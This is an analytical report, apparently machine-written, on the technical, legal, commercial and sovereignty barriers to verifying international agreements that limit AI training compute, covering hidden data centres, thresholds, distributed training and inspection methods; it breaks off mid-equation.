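# Technical, legal, commercial and sovereignty barriers to enforcing international agreements on AI compute

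## What a compute agreement has to achieve, and which questions a technical study answers

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, along with the chips and data centres that supply it. Several groups of researchers and campaigners have proposed international agreements to limit or supervise compute, because they believe that the most advanced AI systems could cause catastrophic harm and that one country's restraint achieves little if its rivals carry on. No such agreement is in force. The detailed studies of these proposals deal mostly with the technical question of whether one country could find out what another is doing with its chips. They have much less on who would have the legal power to demand this information, what the companies that make and own the chips would do, and whether governments would let inspectors in.

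### Why proposals target compute

Training a leading AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, and compute is the easiest of these for a government to control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give four reasons in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. A big training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power, which makes it possible to detect. Whoever holds a chip can prevent others from using it, as a last resort by unplugging it. Inspectors can count chips, and each chip has a known speed. Finally, very few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, note that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed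 for the most advanced ones, and that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory.

The other ingredients are much harder to track and control. Once someone has published an algorithm or a dataset, others can copy it for almost nothing; the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Skilled people are hard to count in any useful way, and civil liberties limit what a state may do to control them. Sastry and colleagues graded compute high on all four of their properties, and graded data, algorithms and talent high on none. The grades are judgements rather than measurements, but the contrast behind them is hard to dispute, because chips, unlike algorithms, are physical objects.

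Governments could instead regulate how people use finished models, as they do with most products. Sastry and colleagues expect them to do that too, but doubt it would be enough for the worst risks. Running a single copy of a model takes comparatively little hardware, and anyone who has stolen or downloaded its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can run it where no regulator is monitoring. Training uses enough hardware for regulators to detect it.

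Limiting compute is still an imperfect way to control AI. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, and some narrow but dangerous systems never needed much. A compute limit will therefore allow more capable systems over time unless the parties keep lowering it, and if they do, they will have to detect smaller facilities.

### Rules, an institution and technical mechanisms

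Koopmanschap and Barten divide an agreement into three components. Rules set out what the parties commit to. An institution enforces the rules, settles disputes and penalises violations. Technical mechanisms, such as chip tracking, on-site inspections and export controls, check compliance and block violations.

The rules usually depend on a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which the agreement forbids an activity or requires a licence or monitoring for it. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of the hardware, so speed multiplied by time gives the total. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four name a threshold, and the totals above which they would ban training outright vary by a factor of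 1,000, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

The strictest of the four also requires monitoring from 10^22 FLOP, and of any cluster with the power of 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip used as a yardstick for others, hence the unit "H100-equivalent". It performs about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. Sixteen of them running at 40% of that speed would pass the monitoring line in about 18 days and reach the banned total in about five years, a gap intended to give the other parties time to notice.

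Declared compute is compute that a party has reported and placed under the agreement's monitoring. Hidden compute consists of chips and facilities above the threshold that nobody has reported. The agreement's mechanisms have to prevent declared compute from being used to break the rules, bring newly made chips under monitoring, and find hidden compute. A regime that does two of these well and one badly is weak, because a violator will take the route least likely to be discovered. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, bases its whole framework on that observation.

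Verification means establishing whether a party is keeping its commitments, while enforcement means preventing violations, or stopping or penalizing the violator. In nuclear non-proliferation, different bodies do these two jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency verifies compliance and reports apparent non-compliance, chiefly to the UN Security Council, but leaves the response to states. Baker and colleagues make the same distinction and write only about verification.

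Verification and enforcement sometimes overlap. A chip with a tamper-proof lock that blocks prohibited jobs does both. The literature's terminology also blurs the distinction. Koopmanschap and Barten use "enforcement breaking point" for the threshold at which a policy stops solving its part of the problem, and the policies that reach that threshold first in their analysis are methods of finding hidden facilities. The term could suggest that they studied punishment, but they do not specify what happens after detection.

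### What the technical studies set aside

Koopmanschap and Barten leave the rules and the institution to others and assess only the technical feasibility of the mechanisms, meaning whether a method would detect or prevent a violation, assuming that someone is allowed to install it and uses it as designed. They list as a limitation that legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions "may bind earlier than technical limits". They also do not model how the United States and China would each satisfy itself that the other's domestic enforcement is genuine.

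Koopmanschap and Barten leave the political question open, whereas Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume substantial political will for coordination on AI. They compare it to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but on a global scale. They also assume that states will be involved in the big AI projects of the future, which leaves most of the problems with private companies out of the analysis. They do not cover enforcement. Within these limits, they conclude that verification of many agreements is probably feasible, even at short notice, provided that the monitored countries take some part in it.

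Scher and Thiergart write that many of the ideal verification technologies do not exist yet, but that increased access can often substitute for them. To locate chips, for example, inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart consider this technically feasible today but politically difficult. The alternative is attestation, in which hardware cryptographically signs a statement about its identity, location or activity. Attestation would spare the host country most of the visits, but they estimate that it is at least two years away. A technical shortfall therefore does not have to prevent an agreement, because negotiators can ask for more intrusive inspection instead. The agreement then depends mainly on whether the host country accepts that.

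Baker and colleagues distinguish more clearly than the other two studies between verifying compliance with a rule and showing that the rule serves its purpose. Even if inspectors could prove that a developer trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations, a separate analysis would have to show that models below that number are safe enough, or that the rule achieves whatever else the parties intended. The choice of threshold comes before any question about compliance, because even perfect compliance with a badly chosen threshold would achieve nothing.

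The paper touches on the non-technical barriers in a table of "broader challenges", which covers participation, penalties and the attribution of violations, with a few lines of options for each. It says less about the legal problem. When explaining who has to prove compliance to whom, Baker and colleagues remark that the party under inspection could be a government, which could constrain private companies on its territory as part of the agreement. Whether a given government has that power under its own law, and how quickly it could get it, needs separate study.

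### Four questions and the evidence for each

Taken together, the omissions leave an agreement with four tests to pass:

- Would anyone find a violation? (technical feasibility)
- Could anyone compel compliance? (legal enforceability)
- Would companies cooperate? (commercial resistance)
- Would states admit the checks, and stay in? (the sovereignty barrier)

Answering the question about finding violations takes measurements and prototypes. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that detection degrades sharply below about 10,000 H100-equivalents is evidence of this kind, but a hostile team's year-long attempt to fool a monitoring device would be better evidence. Little such testing has been done. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and could outline a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but they still expect that a determined state could get round the hardware-based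 methods until there is substantial further research.

Legal enforceability means that some authority has the lawful power to compel companies or states to comply, and a remedy if they do not. The evidence is in statutes, court decisions and treaty texts. A treaty binds the states that join it, but the firm that owns a data centre usually has a legal duty to comply only through national legislation that implements the treaty. Enforceability in a particular country therefore depends on whether an official may enter the data centre, copy its records or order its machines switched off, and whether the owner could get the order overturned.

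Existing rules are useful precedents only if read narrowly. The L.A. Times article *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that the US government restricted remote access to advanced American chips and servers in November 2026, after months of argument inside the administration. This is some evidence that Washington can regulate who uses such hardware, unless a court decides otherwise, but hardly any that it could open American data centres to Chinese or international inspectors, which would require a different legal power and serve a different purpose.

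Commercial resistance is companies' opposition to a measure because of what it would cost them, the sales they would lose or the trade secrets it would expose. A study of it needs figures for all three, and a record of whether firms lobbied, sued, complied or moved when earlier rules arrived. Companies' public statements are weaker evidence. Their incentives are mixed. Baker and colleagues cite reporting that technology lobbyists told the US Congress strict safety rules would hand the American lead to China, but they also argue that chip companies could gain revenue if reliable checks on how buyers use exported chips replaced bans on whole countries. They describe a voluntary pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety evaluations with the developer Anthropic and the group OpenMined. The pilot shows little more than that one company will cooperate when the stakes are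 low and the secrets stay protected.

The remaining barrier, sovereignty, is a state's refusal to accept outside inspection, foreign-controlled hardware or limits on its own capabilities. The best evidence is a negotiating record showing what a delegation offered, what it refused, and whether managed access (inspection under agreed restrictions that protect secrets unrelated to compliance) changed its mind. No such public record exists for compute limits, so analysts have to rely on how states have behaved in negotiations on related subjects.

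Recent US and Chinese conduct is discouraging for anyone who wants a treaty. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In September they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. As reported, neither commitment obliges anyone to admit an inspector or reveal where the chips are. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future"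 (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

I guess that most diplomats would say this should carry quite a lot of weight for the next year or two, and much less after that.

Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks each led to deep and fairly quick international cooperation, in the first case between bitter rivals. A government's position in November 2026 reflects the circumstances at that time, and it could change after an AI disaster.

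### Why the division of labour is sound, and how readers misuse it

It is still reasonable to study the technical question alone, partly because it requires different skills. An engineer who can estimate a data centre's cooling load has no special insight into treaty law. A negative technical result is also useful without any political analysis, because if a method would fail even with full access, there is no point in negotiating for that access.

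There is also reason to start the technical work before governments want an agreement. Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the approaches they survey need years of research before anyone could use them, so most would not be ready if engineers waited. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect that reliable checks on chip activity would make governments more willing to sign, because permitted work could continue.

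The trouble starts when someone reads "technically feasible" as "enforceable". A technical study estimates the chance of detecting a violation given that the checks are in place, which one can write P(D | A), with A for access and D for detection. A government deciding whether to rely on an agreement needs the chance that the checks are in place, that they detect the violation, and that an effective response R follows:

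P(A) × P(D | A) × P(R | A and D)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of detecting a violation with full access is 95%, the chance of getting that access is 30%, and the chance of an effective response is 50%. Multiplied together, these give about a 14% chance that a violation is detected and effectively answered. The state most tempted to cheat is probably also the most likely to refuse access, so using an average figure for access would make the result too high. The other parties can partly remedy this by treating a refusal as a sign of guilt, as Baker and colleagues note happens in nuclear non-proliferation, but the outcome then depends on what those parties are prepared to do about it.

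Koopmanschap and Barten argue that, in the worst case, the parties could halt the manufacture of new AI chips, because only a handful of plants and suppliers exist. This is convincing as a claim about factories, but it leaves open who would give the order to TSMC, under what law, who would bear the losses, and whether Taiwan, the United States and China would all accept it. Because there are so few plants, fewer governments have to agree, but each of them can block the whole measure.

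The opposite misreading is just as easy to make. Someone convinced that no great power will ever admit inspectors may conclude that verification is impossible, when they have shown only that it is unwelcome. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that other frictions "may" bind earlier, but they did not investigate this, so their remark is not evidence that those frictions do bind first. That claim can be tested only against a specific agreement, with its threshold and parties named.

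## Finding hidden compute: where the technical limits lie

An agreement's threshold determines the size of the smallest facility that could violate it, and therefore how small a facility the other parties must be able to find. Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether each kind of measure would still work if a violation needed fewer chips. They judge that most would, but the exceptions are the methods for finding hidden compute, which begin to fail at facility sizes that matter for some of the proposed agreements.

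### Three ways for chips to slip out of control

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that anyone with enough chips to violate the agreement must keep them under a control regime, meaning in facilities where inspectors or devices would detect and stop a forbidden run. This requires three tasks, which they call preventing escape from the control regime, preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition (newly made chips that never enter the regime), and detecting hidden capacity (undeclared chips that someone already owned when the agreement took effect).

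Koopmanschap and Barten expect escape to be preventable at any threshold, mainly because the parties have a crude fallback. If cameras, inspectors and power measurements leave doubt about what the chips are doing, the parties can switch the chips off and check that they stay off. Inspectors monitor each chip individually, so a lower threshold does not create a gap, although it raises the cost by bringing more operators under the rules. This judgement covers only specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. They also say it is an open question whether external devices could monitor every older chip that lacks built-in security.

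For new chips, Koopmanschap and Barten rely on the narrow supply chain. The parties would track every AI chip from fabrication to its installation in a monitored facility, refuse other transfers by default, and halt production at any plant they could not track. Thefts in transit matter more when a violation takes fewer chips, but there is no particular size at which tracking suddenly stops working. The main weakness is secret chip plants, though Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build one for frontier chips today. They argue that even if simpler chips became good enough, a secret plant would be easier to find than the data centres inspectors would be looking for by then. Ansari (2026) is more concerned about timing, and warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 mechanisms, that the period in which a few firms dominate chip manufacturing is already ending.

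Both conclusions are predictions, and no one has tested either regime at scale. The shutdown fallback is the most plausible part because it needs no new technology.

Detecting hidden capacity is harder because inspectors do not know whether there is anything to find. If every new chip goes into a monitored facility, the hidden stock cannot grow, so they have to search only once, when the agreement begins. But a government that intended to cheat could set chips aside throughout the negotiations. The literature has given this problem the least attention. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the contents of eight proposals into tables, which list 15 kinds of measure against escape, 11 against uncontrolled acquisition and 8 for finding hidden facilities.

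### What researchers have found from public records

The best public evidence on what a search can find comes from two databases compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. One, *AI Chip Owners*, estimates who owns the world's AI chips, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. The other catalogues large data centres, using satellite images, permits and company statements. Using these databases, Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million went to China and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

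Koopmanschap and Barten applied the 15% to the wrong total. The figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published in November 2025, where it describes 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. Their total is later and larger. It also appears to be in H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch AI uses to report ownership, which measure computing capacity, so the number of physical chips will be different. Neither point weakens their argument, which needs only that most compute had no publicly known address.

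That is becoming less true. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the catalogue's coverage at 44% of global AI compute, across 86 sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts it at 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. By then, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, the catalogue had reached 96 sites, most of them in the United States, with 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. A small team using public sources and commercial satellite images has roughly tripled the catalogue's coverage in a year.

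Epoch AI's method limits what one can conclude from this. Its researchers usually start with an announcement, a news story or a permit before turning to satellite images. For instance, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked there for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. A builder who announced nothing and filed no public permits would give them much less to start from. They also warn that they can miss sites below 100 megawatts (MW), of which there may be many.

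Epoch AI's work on China is some evidence that the approach works in other countries, although it is easier to estimate the capacity of a known facility than to find an unknown one. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, a site in Tennessee with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The Huawei site is therefore equal to roughly 78,000 H100s.

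The ownership figures also have gaps. They record who bought the chips, not where they are, and companies often build outside their home country. The Chinese total excludes smuggled chips, so some of the hardware listed under other owners may be in China. Smuggled chips are also an obvious source for a secret cluster. Declared compute is much easier to account for. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If those five companies declared their chips honestly, inspectors would know about most of the world's stock.

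### How a data centre fades into the background

Koopmanschap and Barten's main number, 10,000 H100-equivalents, comes from Joshua Clymer's 2025 test of a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the number rests on this single piece of open research. The program found every site in its sample that drew more than 10 MW, which is about what 10,000 H100s need, and missed the four smaller sites, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The test is good evidence that detection is possible at 10 MW, but the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could lie anywhere in that range. More effort or better sensors might lower it further, and intelligence agencies may already have done so.

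A search also depends on the rate of false alarms. If a program wrongly flagged 1% of a country's 100,000 large industrial buildings, inspectors would have 1,000 false leads to follow up, which is feasible only if they have a right of entry. They would also need to follow up the data centres it correctly flagged, because satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, as Scher and Thiergart point out.

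Size matters so much because cooling equipment is the most visible part of a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten work out what a facility would look like at three sizes, using equipment makers' designs and American statistics on commercial buildings.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Steady power draw | Cooling visible from outside | What resembles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of its size |
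| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or a pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | about 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings have such units |

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of 18,500 square metres or less have cooling towers, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a bank of towers beside such a small facility stands out. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents does not stand out in this way.

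Cooling is an imperfect clue even for big sites. Epoch AI notes that the standard Amazon data centre lacks the obvious outdoor fans on which the estimate depends, but can still house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. That could well amount to more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

Electricity use also becomes less useful for finding AI data centres as they get smaller. These facilities draw a high, flat load day and night, which is unusual for a commercial building. An electricity company would certainly notice a 10 MW customer, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. The US government has counted 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity above 10,000 MW. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten puts the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335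 to 1,325 worldwide, which is probably an undercount. The estimate for those above 0.1 MW is 10,000 to 30,000, and a facility near that size also blends in with millions of ordinary business customers. Inspectors would need utilities to share their records, and a facility with its own generators would not appear in them. According to Ansari, no published study has measured how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training.

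The two signals are still worth combining, since a building that looks ordinary may use an unusual amount of electricity. Other methods mostly help once a site is under suspicion. Seismic and acoustic sensors have to be near the site, and outside eavesdroppers cannot see the heavy traffic between chips in a training run because it stays on the internal network. Whistleblowers and sales records can point to a site directly, but they are less likely to expose a smaller facility, which employs fewer people and buys less. Baker and colleagues suggest also asking the suppliers of the many specialised components that data centres need besides chips.

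Hidden compute will slowly become harder to find as hardware gets more efficient, because cameras and meters detect power use, not the number of operations, which is the measure used in agreements. Epoch AI's figures for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, imply about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a 10 MW building can already hold about 12,000 H100-equivalents.

### When someone is trying to hide

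These estimates all assume a facility that makes no effort to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if their operators actively concealed them, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Their conclusion rests mostly on judgement, and they list concealment among the questions they have not investigated enough.

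They do offer a rough ceiling on the size of a secret cluster. Investigators could probably trace much of the 4.5 million without an identified owner, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That ceiling is too high to help, because a million H100s working together could finish, in about a month, the largest run that any of these proposals forbids. Smuggling makes even this ceiling doubtful, because a chip with a known buyer may have gone elsewhere.

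Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater. They found that a rich and determined state could, but probably wouldn't, because underground or disguised sites on land would be easier. Negotiators therefore need not worry much about the seabed, but the finding is no reassurance about concealment in general. Baker and colleagues expect inspections to struggle against well-hidden data centres with strong operational security.

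### What the choice of threshold changes

Whether any of this matters depends on how many chips a violator needs, which follows from the agreement's threshold. The four proposals that name a threshold ban training above these totals:

- Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt dangerous advances in AI through a coalition led by the United States and China. Their limit is 10^24 FLOP.
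- Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), set it at 10^25.
- Andrea Miotti and colleagues, in *A Narrow Path* (2025), set it at 10^27.
- Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), also sets it at 10^27.

Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so we again assume that an H100 reaches 40% of its peak speed, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Ten thousand H100s perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so a run of 10^24 operations takes 250,000 seconds, or about three days.

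| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

A violator who wants to finish a run within a year needs about 80 H100s to pass 10^24 FLOP, 800 to pass 10^25 and 80,000 to pass 10^27. Eighty chips fit in a shipping container, and neither satellite images nor electricity metering would reveal them. Eight hundred would be almost as hard to find. A site with 80,000 would probably be discovered unless its owner went to great lengths to hide it. Technical limits therefore severely restrict enforcement of an agreement with either of the lower thresholds, but only slightly restrict enforcement of one that forbids runs above 10^27.

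The times in the table would halve if the training run used 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes that most leading training runs now do. A violator willing to train for longer would also need fewer chips. Over five years, 16,000 H100s would be enough to reach 10^27, and Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden site of that size.

The looser proposals are also stricter than their bans suggest, because they require a licence well below the forbidden level. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *A Narrow Path* requires one for clusters faster than 10^17 operations a second (roughly 100 H100s), and *Keep the Future Human* for clusters faster than 10^18 (roughly 1,000). Inspectors could enforce the ban on giant runs with some confidence and still have no reliable way to find unlicensed clusters just above the licensing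 threshold. In the same comparison, the proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre include none of the eight kinds of measure for detecting hidden capacity.

Supporters of the 10^24 limit can reasonably reply that if models only become dangerous at around 10^27, the low limit provides a safety margin. A violator who slightly exceeds it with 80 hidden chips has broken the agreement without endangering anyone, because doing real harm would still take 80,000. On this view, inspectors should worry more about the amount of compute at which danger begins than about the limit in the treaty. This argument is convincing as long as the danger level stays high.

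### Algorithmic progress

Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to lower the danger level, so the threshold would have to fall too. They don't say how fast, and the rate makes a large difference. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three every year, what takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over four years and 10^24 in a little over six. The number of chips the one-year violator needs would fall from 80,000 to 800, and then to 80. If the compute needed only halved each year, these reductions would take nearly seven years and about ten years.

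An agreement could try to slow this down by restricting dangerous AI research as well as large training runs, as Scher and colleagues propose. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of such restrictions to future work. Inspectors would find research much harder to observe than chips.

An agreement meant to keep a particular capability out of reach would have to lower its compute threshold over time, but existing law may be moving in the opposite direction. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, and Ansari reports a recommendation to raise that threshold to 10^26. Raising it makes sense for a regulator who wants to supervise only the leading models as the compute used to train them grows.

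### Distributed training

Large training runs normally need their chips close together, because the chips exchange results after every step over connections much faster than the ordinary internet. DiLoCo, a method from 2023, loosens this requirement. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the groups average their changes and continue from the result. If they synchronise rarely enough, slow connections delay training only a little. A violator could spread one forbidden run over many small sites, none of which breaks a limit on its own.

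The method has made steady progress. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) cites successful training of models with up to 10 billion parameters and up to 500 times less communication, but notes that researchers have rarely checked how such models perform on practical tasks. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites work in which the method improved as models grew and sometimes beat conventional training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, developed it further. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaced exact averaging across all groups with an approximate version. With this change, the chips spent much more of their time computing and coped better with failed connections, and the models trained about as well.

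The published demonstrations still use far less compute than the thresholds. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion word fragments takes about 6 × 10^22 operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each fragment. That is less than a tenth of the strictest of the four thresholds.

The 10^24 proposal came from staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has since found it vulnerable to this kind of evasion. The proposal already forbade linking clusters below its 16-H100 line for a joint run. But if inspectors found one of thousands of small clusters assembled in secret, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes extending registration to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in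 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites. The evader would need tens of thousands of sites, each with technicians who might reveal the operation.

MIRI concludes that such an operation would very probably be discovered. This estimate calls for some caution because it comes from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to untested sizes, and because MIRI is assessing its own proposal. MIRI also assumes that the parties will locate a very large share of existing chips when the agreement starts, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider the hardest part.

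Distributed training means that inspectors would have to limit the total number of hidden chips, rather than just rule out any large hidden site. Sales and ownership records are more useful for this than satellites. How well MIRI's other safeguards work again depends on the threshold. Even if splitting up the work did not reduce efficiency, a one-year run of 10^27 operations would take about 5,000 sites of 16 H100s, and it is hard to believe that nobody at any of them would talk, whereas a one-year run of 10^24 would take about five sites.

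## Checking declared compute, and the permission each method needs

Once a government has declared a data centre, inspectors know where the chips are but must still establish what they are doing. Baker and colleagues divide this into two tasks, confirming that the reported work happened as reported and met the rules, and confirming that the operator ran nothing else. Ruling out unreported work is harder because no single record can show that none took place.

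Scher and Thiergart call one solution "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of the work its chips have done, and inspectors test whether the entries are true. The operator then argues that the unaccounted chip-hours are too few for a violation.

A lower threshold requires a more complete register. Assuming, as before, that an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has about 88 million chip-hours in a year, so its operator could reach 10^24 with 0.8% of them. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the site's chip-hours. For a threshold of 10^25, they would have to account for about 92%. The site could not reach 10^27 in a year even if it used all its chip-hours for one run.

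### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. They consider the layers largely independent and expect that any one, if fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself.

- Security features built into the chips would log what the chips run. They allow the closest scrutiny, but one side may not trust the other side's chip suppliers, and operators may have to replace older, insecure chips.
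- Network taps would copy the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips.
- Analogue sensors, such as power meters, would give an estimate of how much computing took place. Inspectors would compare this with the declared total and rerun some of the declared work to check it.
- Whistleblower programmes would encourage staff to report violations. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.
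- Interviews with staff might expose inconsistencies, unless the people involved can lie convincingly.
- National intelligence agencies would collect their own evidence. They may need no cooperation from the other side, but third parties would find it hard to check what they report.

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need little or no new technology, so states could start with those while engineers develop the rest.

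The scheme is meant for thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Three thousand H100s perform about 10^25 operations in three months, so the scheme suits agreements with a threshold around that level or higher. The strictest proposal forbids a run of 10^24 operations, which is a tenth of that size.

### Inspectors and cameras

Inspectors start by counting the chips. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe inspectors who compare each chip's identifier with the declared inventory and look for signs of tampering. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly uses numbered seals to show whether anyone has moved or opened nuclear material. Between visits, cameras would confirm that the declared chips stay where they are.

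Inspectors can count a site's chips, but a rack of chips looks much the same whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. Wasil and colleagues note that inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs to detect a forbidden training run. Inspection mainly requires access, but it therefore also requires an agreement about hardware. An operator could try to defeat it by hiding some chips or doctoring the logs.

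Ansari rates physical inspection as currently deployable. That is reasonable for scheduled visits to count hardware, but too generous for the inspections two rivals would want. Ansari also cites an AI audit framework by Miles Brundage and others, whose highest level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests on samples of hardware and continuous monitoring designed to detect deception. Its creators consider that level neither technically nor organisationally feasible yet.

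### Rerunning samples of declared work

Inspectors can test whether a register is true by repeating some of the work it records. Yonadav Shavit proposed a version of this in 2023, which Ansari summarises. During training, software on the chip periodically saves a snapshot of the model's weights and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the snapshot. A server the inspectors trust receives the hashes. The inspectors later choose a stretch of training, the developer hands over the snapshots and data for it, and a cluster both sides trust repeats the calculation. If the result matches the next snapshot, the record of that stretch is probably true.

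Inspectors need to rerun only a small part of the recorded work. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and they pick *k* records at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks would catch misreporting of 0.1% of records with 96% probability, regardless of how many records there are. About 400 checks would give the same probability of catching the operator who used 0.8% of a site's time on a forbidden run. This assumes that each record covers the same amount of chip time and that a rerun always exposes a false one.

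A partial rerun may fail to expose a false record, because a developer could prepare code and data specifically to pass it. Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries as an open research problem. Repeated AI calculations also tend to differ slightly, since chips round their results and may add numbers in a different order each time. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small discrepancies, which a cheat could exploit. This problem is shrinking. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software in April 2026 that makes a leading model's calculations exactly repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed.

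Ansari still places proof of training among the methods that require research and development, because the existing protocols are not provably secure. Better protocols would still not reveal a job that the operator never entered in the register, because rerunning tests only the entries. To detect unregistered jobs, inspectors need an independent estimate of how much work the chips did.

### Measuring power

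Electricity use provides one such estimate. Inspectors could meter an operator's power to calculate the maximum amount of computing, or study the pattern of consumption to work out what kind of computing it is.

Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as power consumption, network traffic and chip activity. That figure comes from cooperative settings, and nobody had systematically tested the classifiers against deliberate attempts to disguise training. Even 95% accuracy would not be enough to enforce a low threshold, because the classifier would get one job in 20 wrong, while a violation may take less than 1% of a site's yearly capacity.

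Researchers have since begun to work on the adversarial case. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) treats the operator as an opponent and the inspector's task as a statistical test. It describes the power behind the meter as

P_fac(t) = P_0 + P_AI(t)

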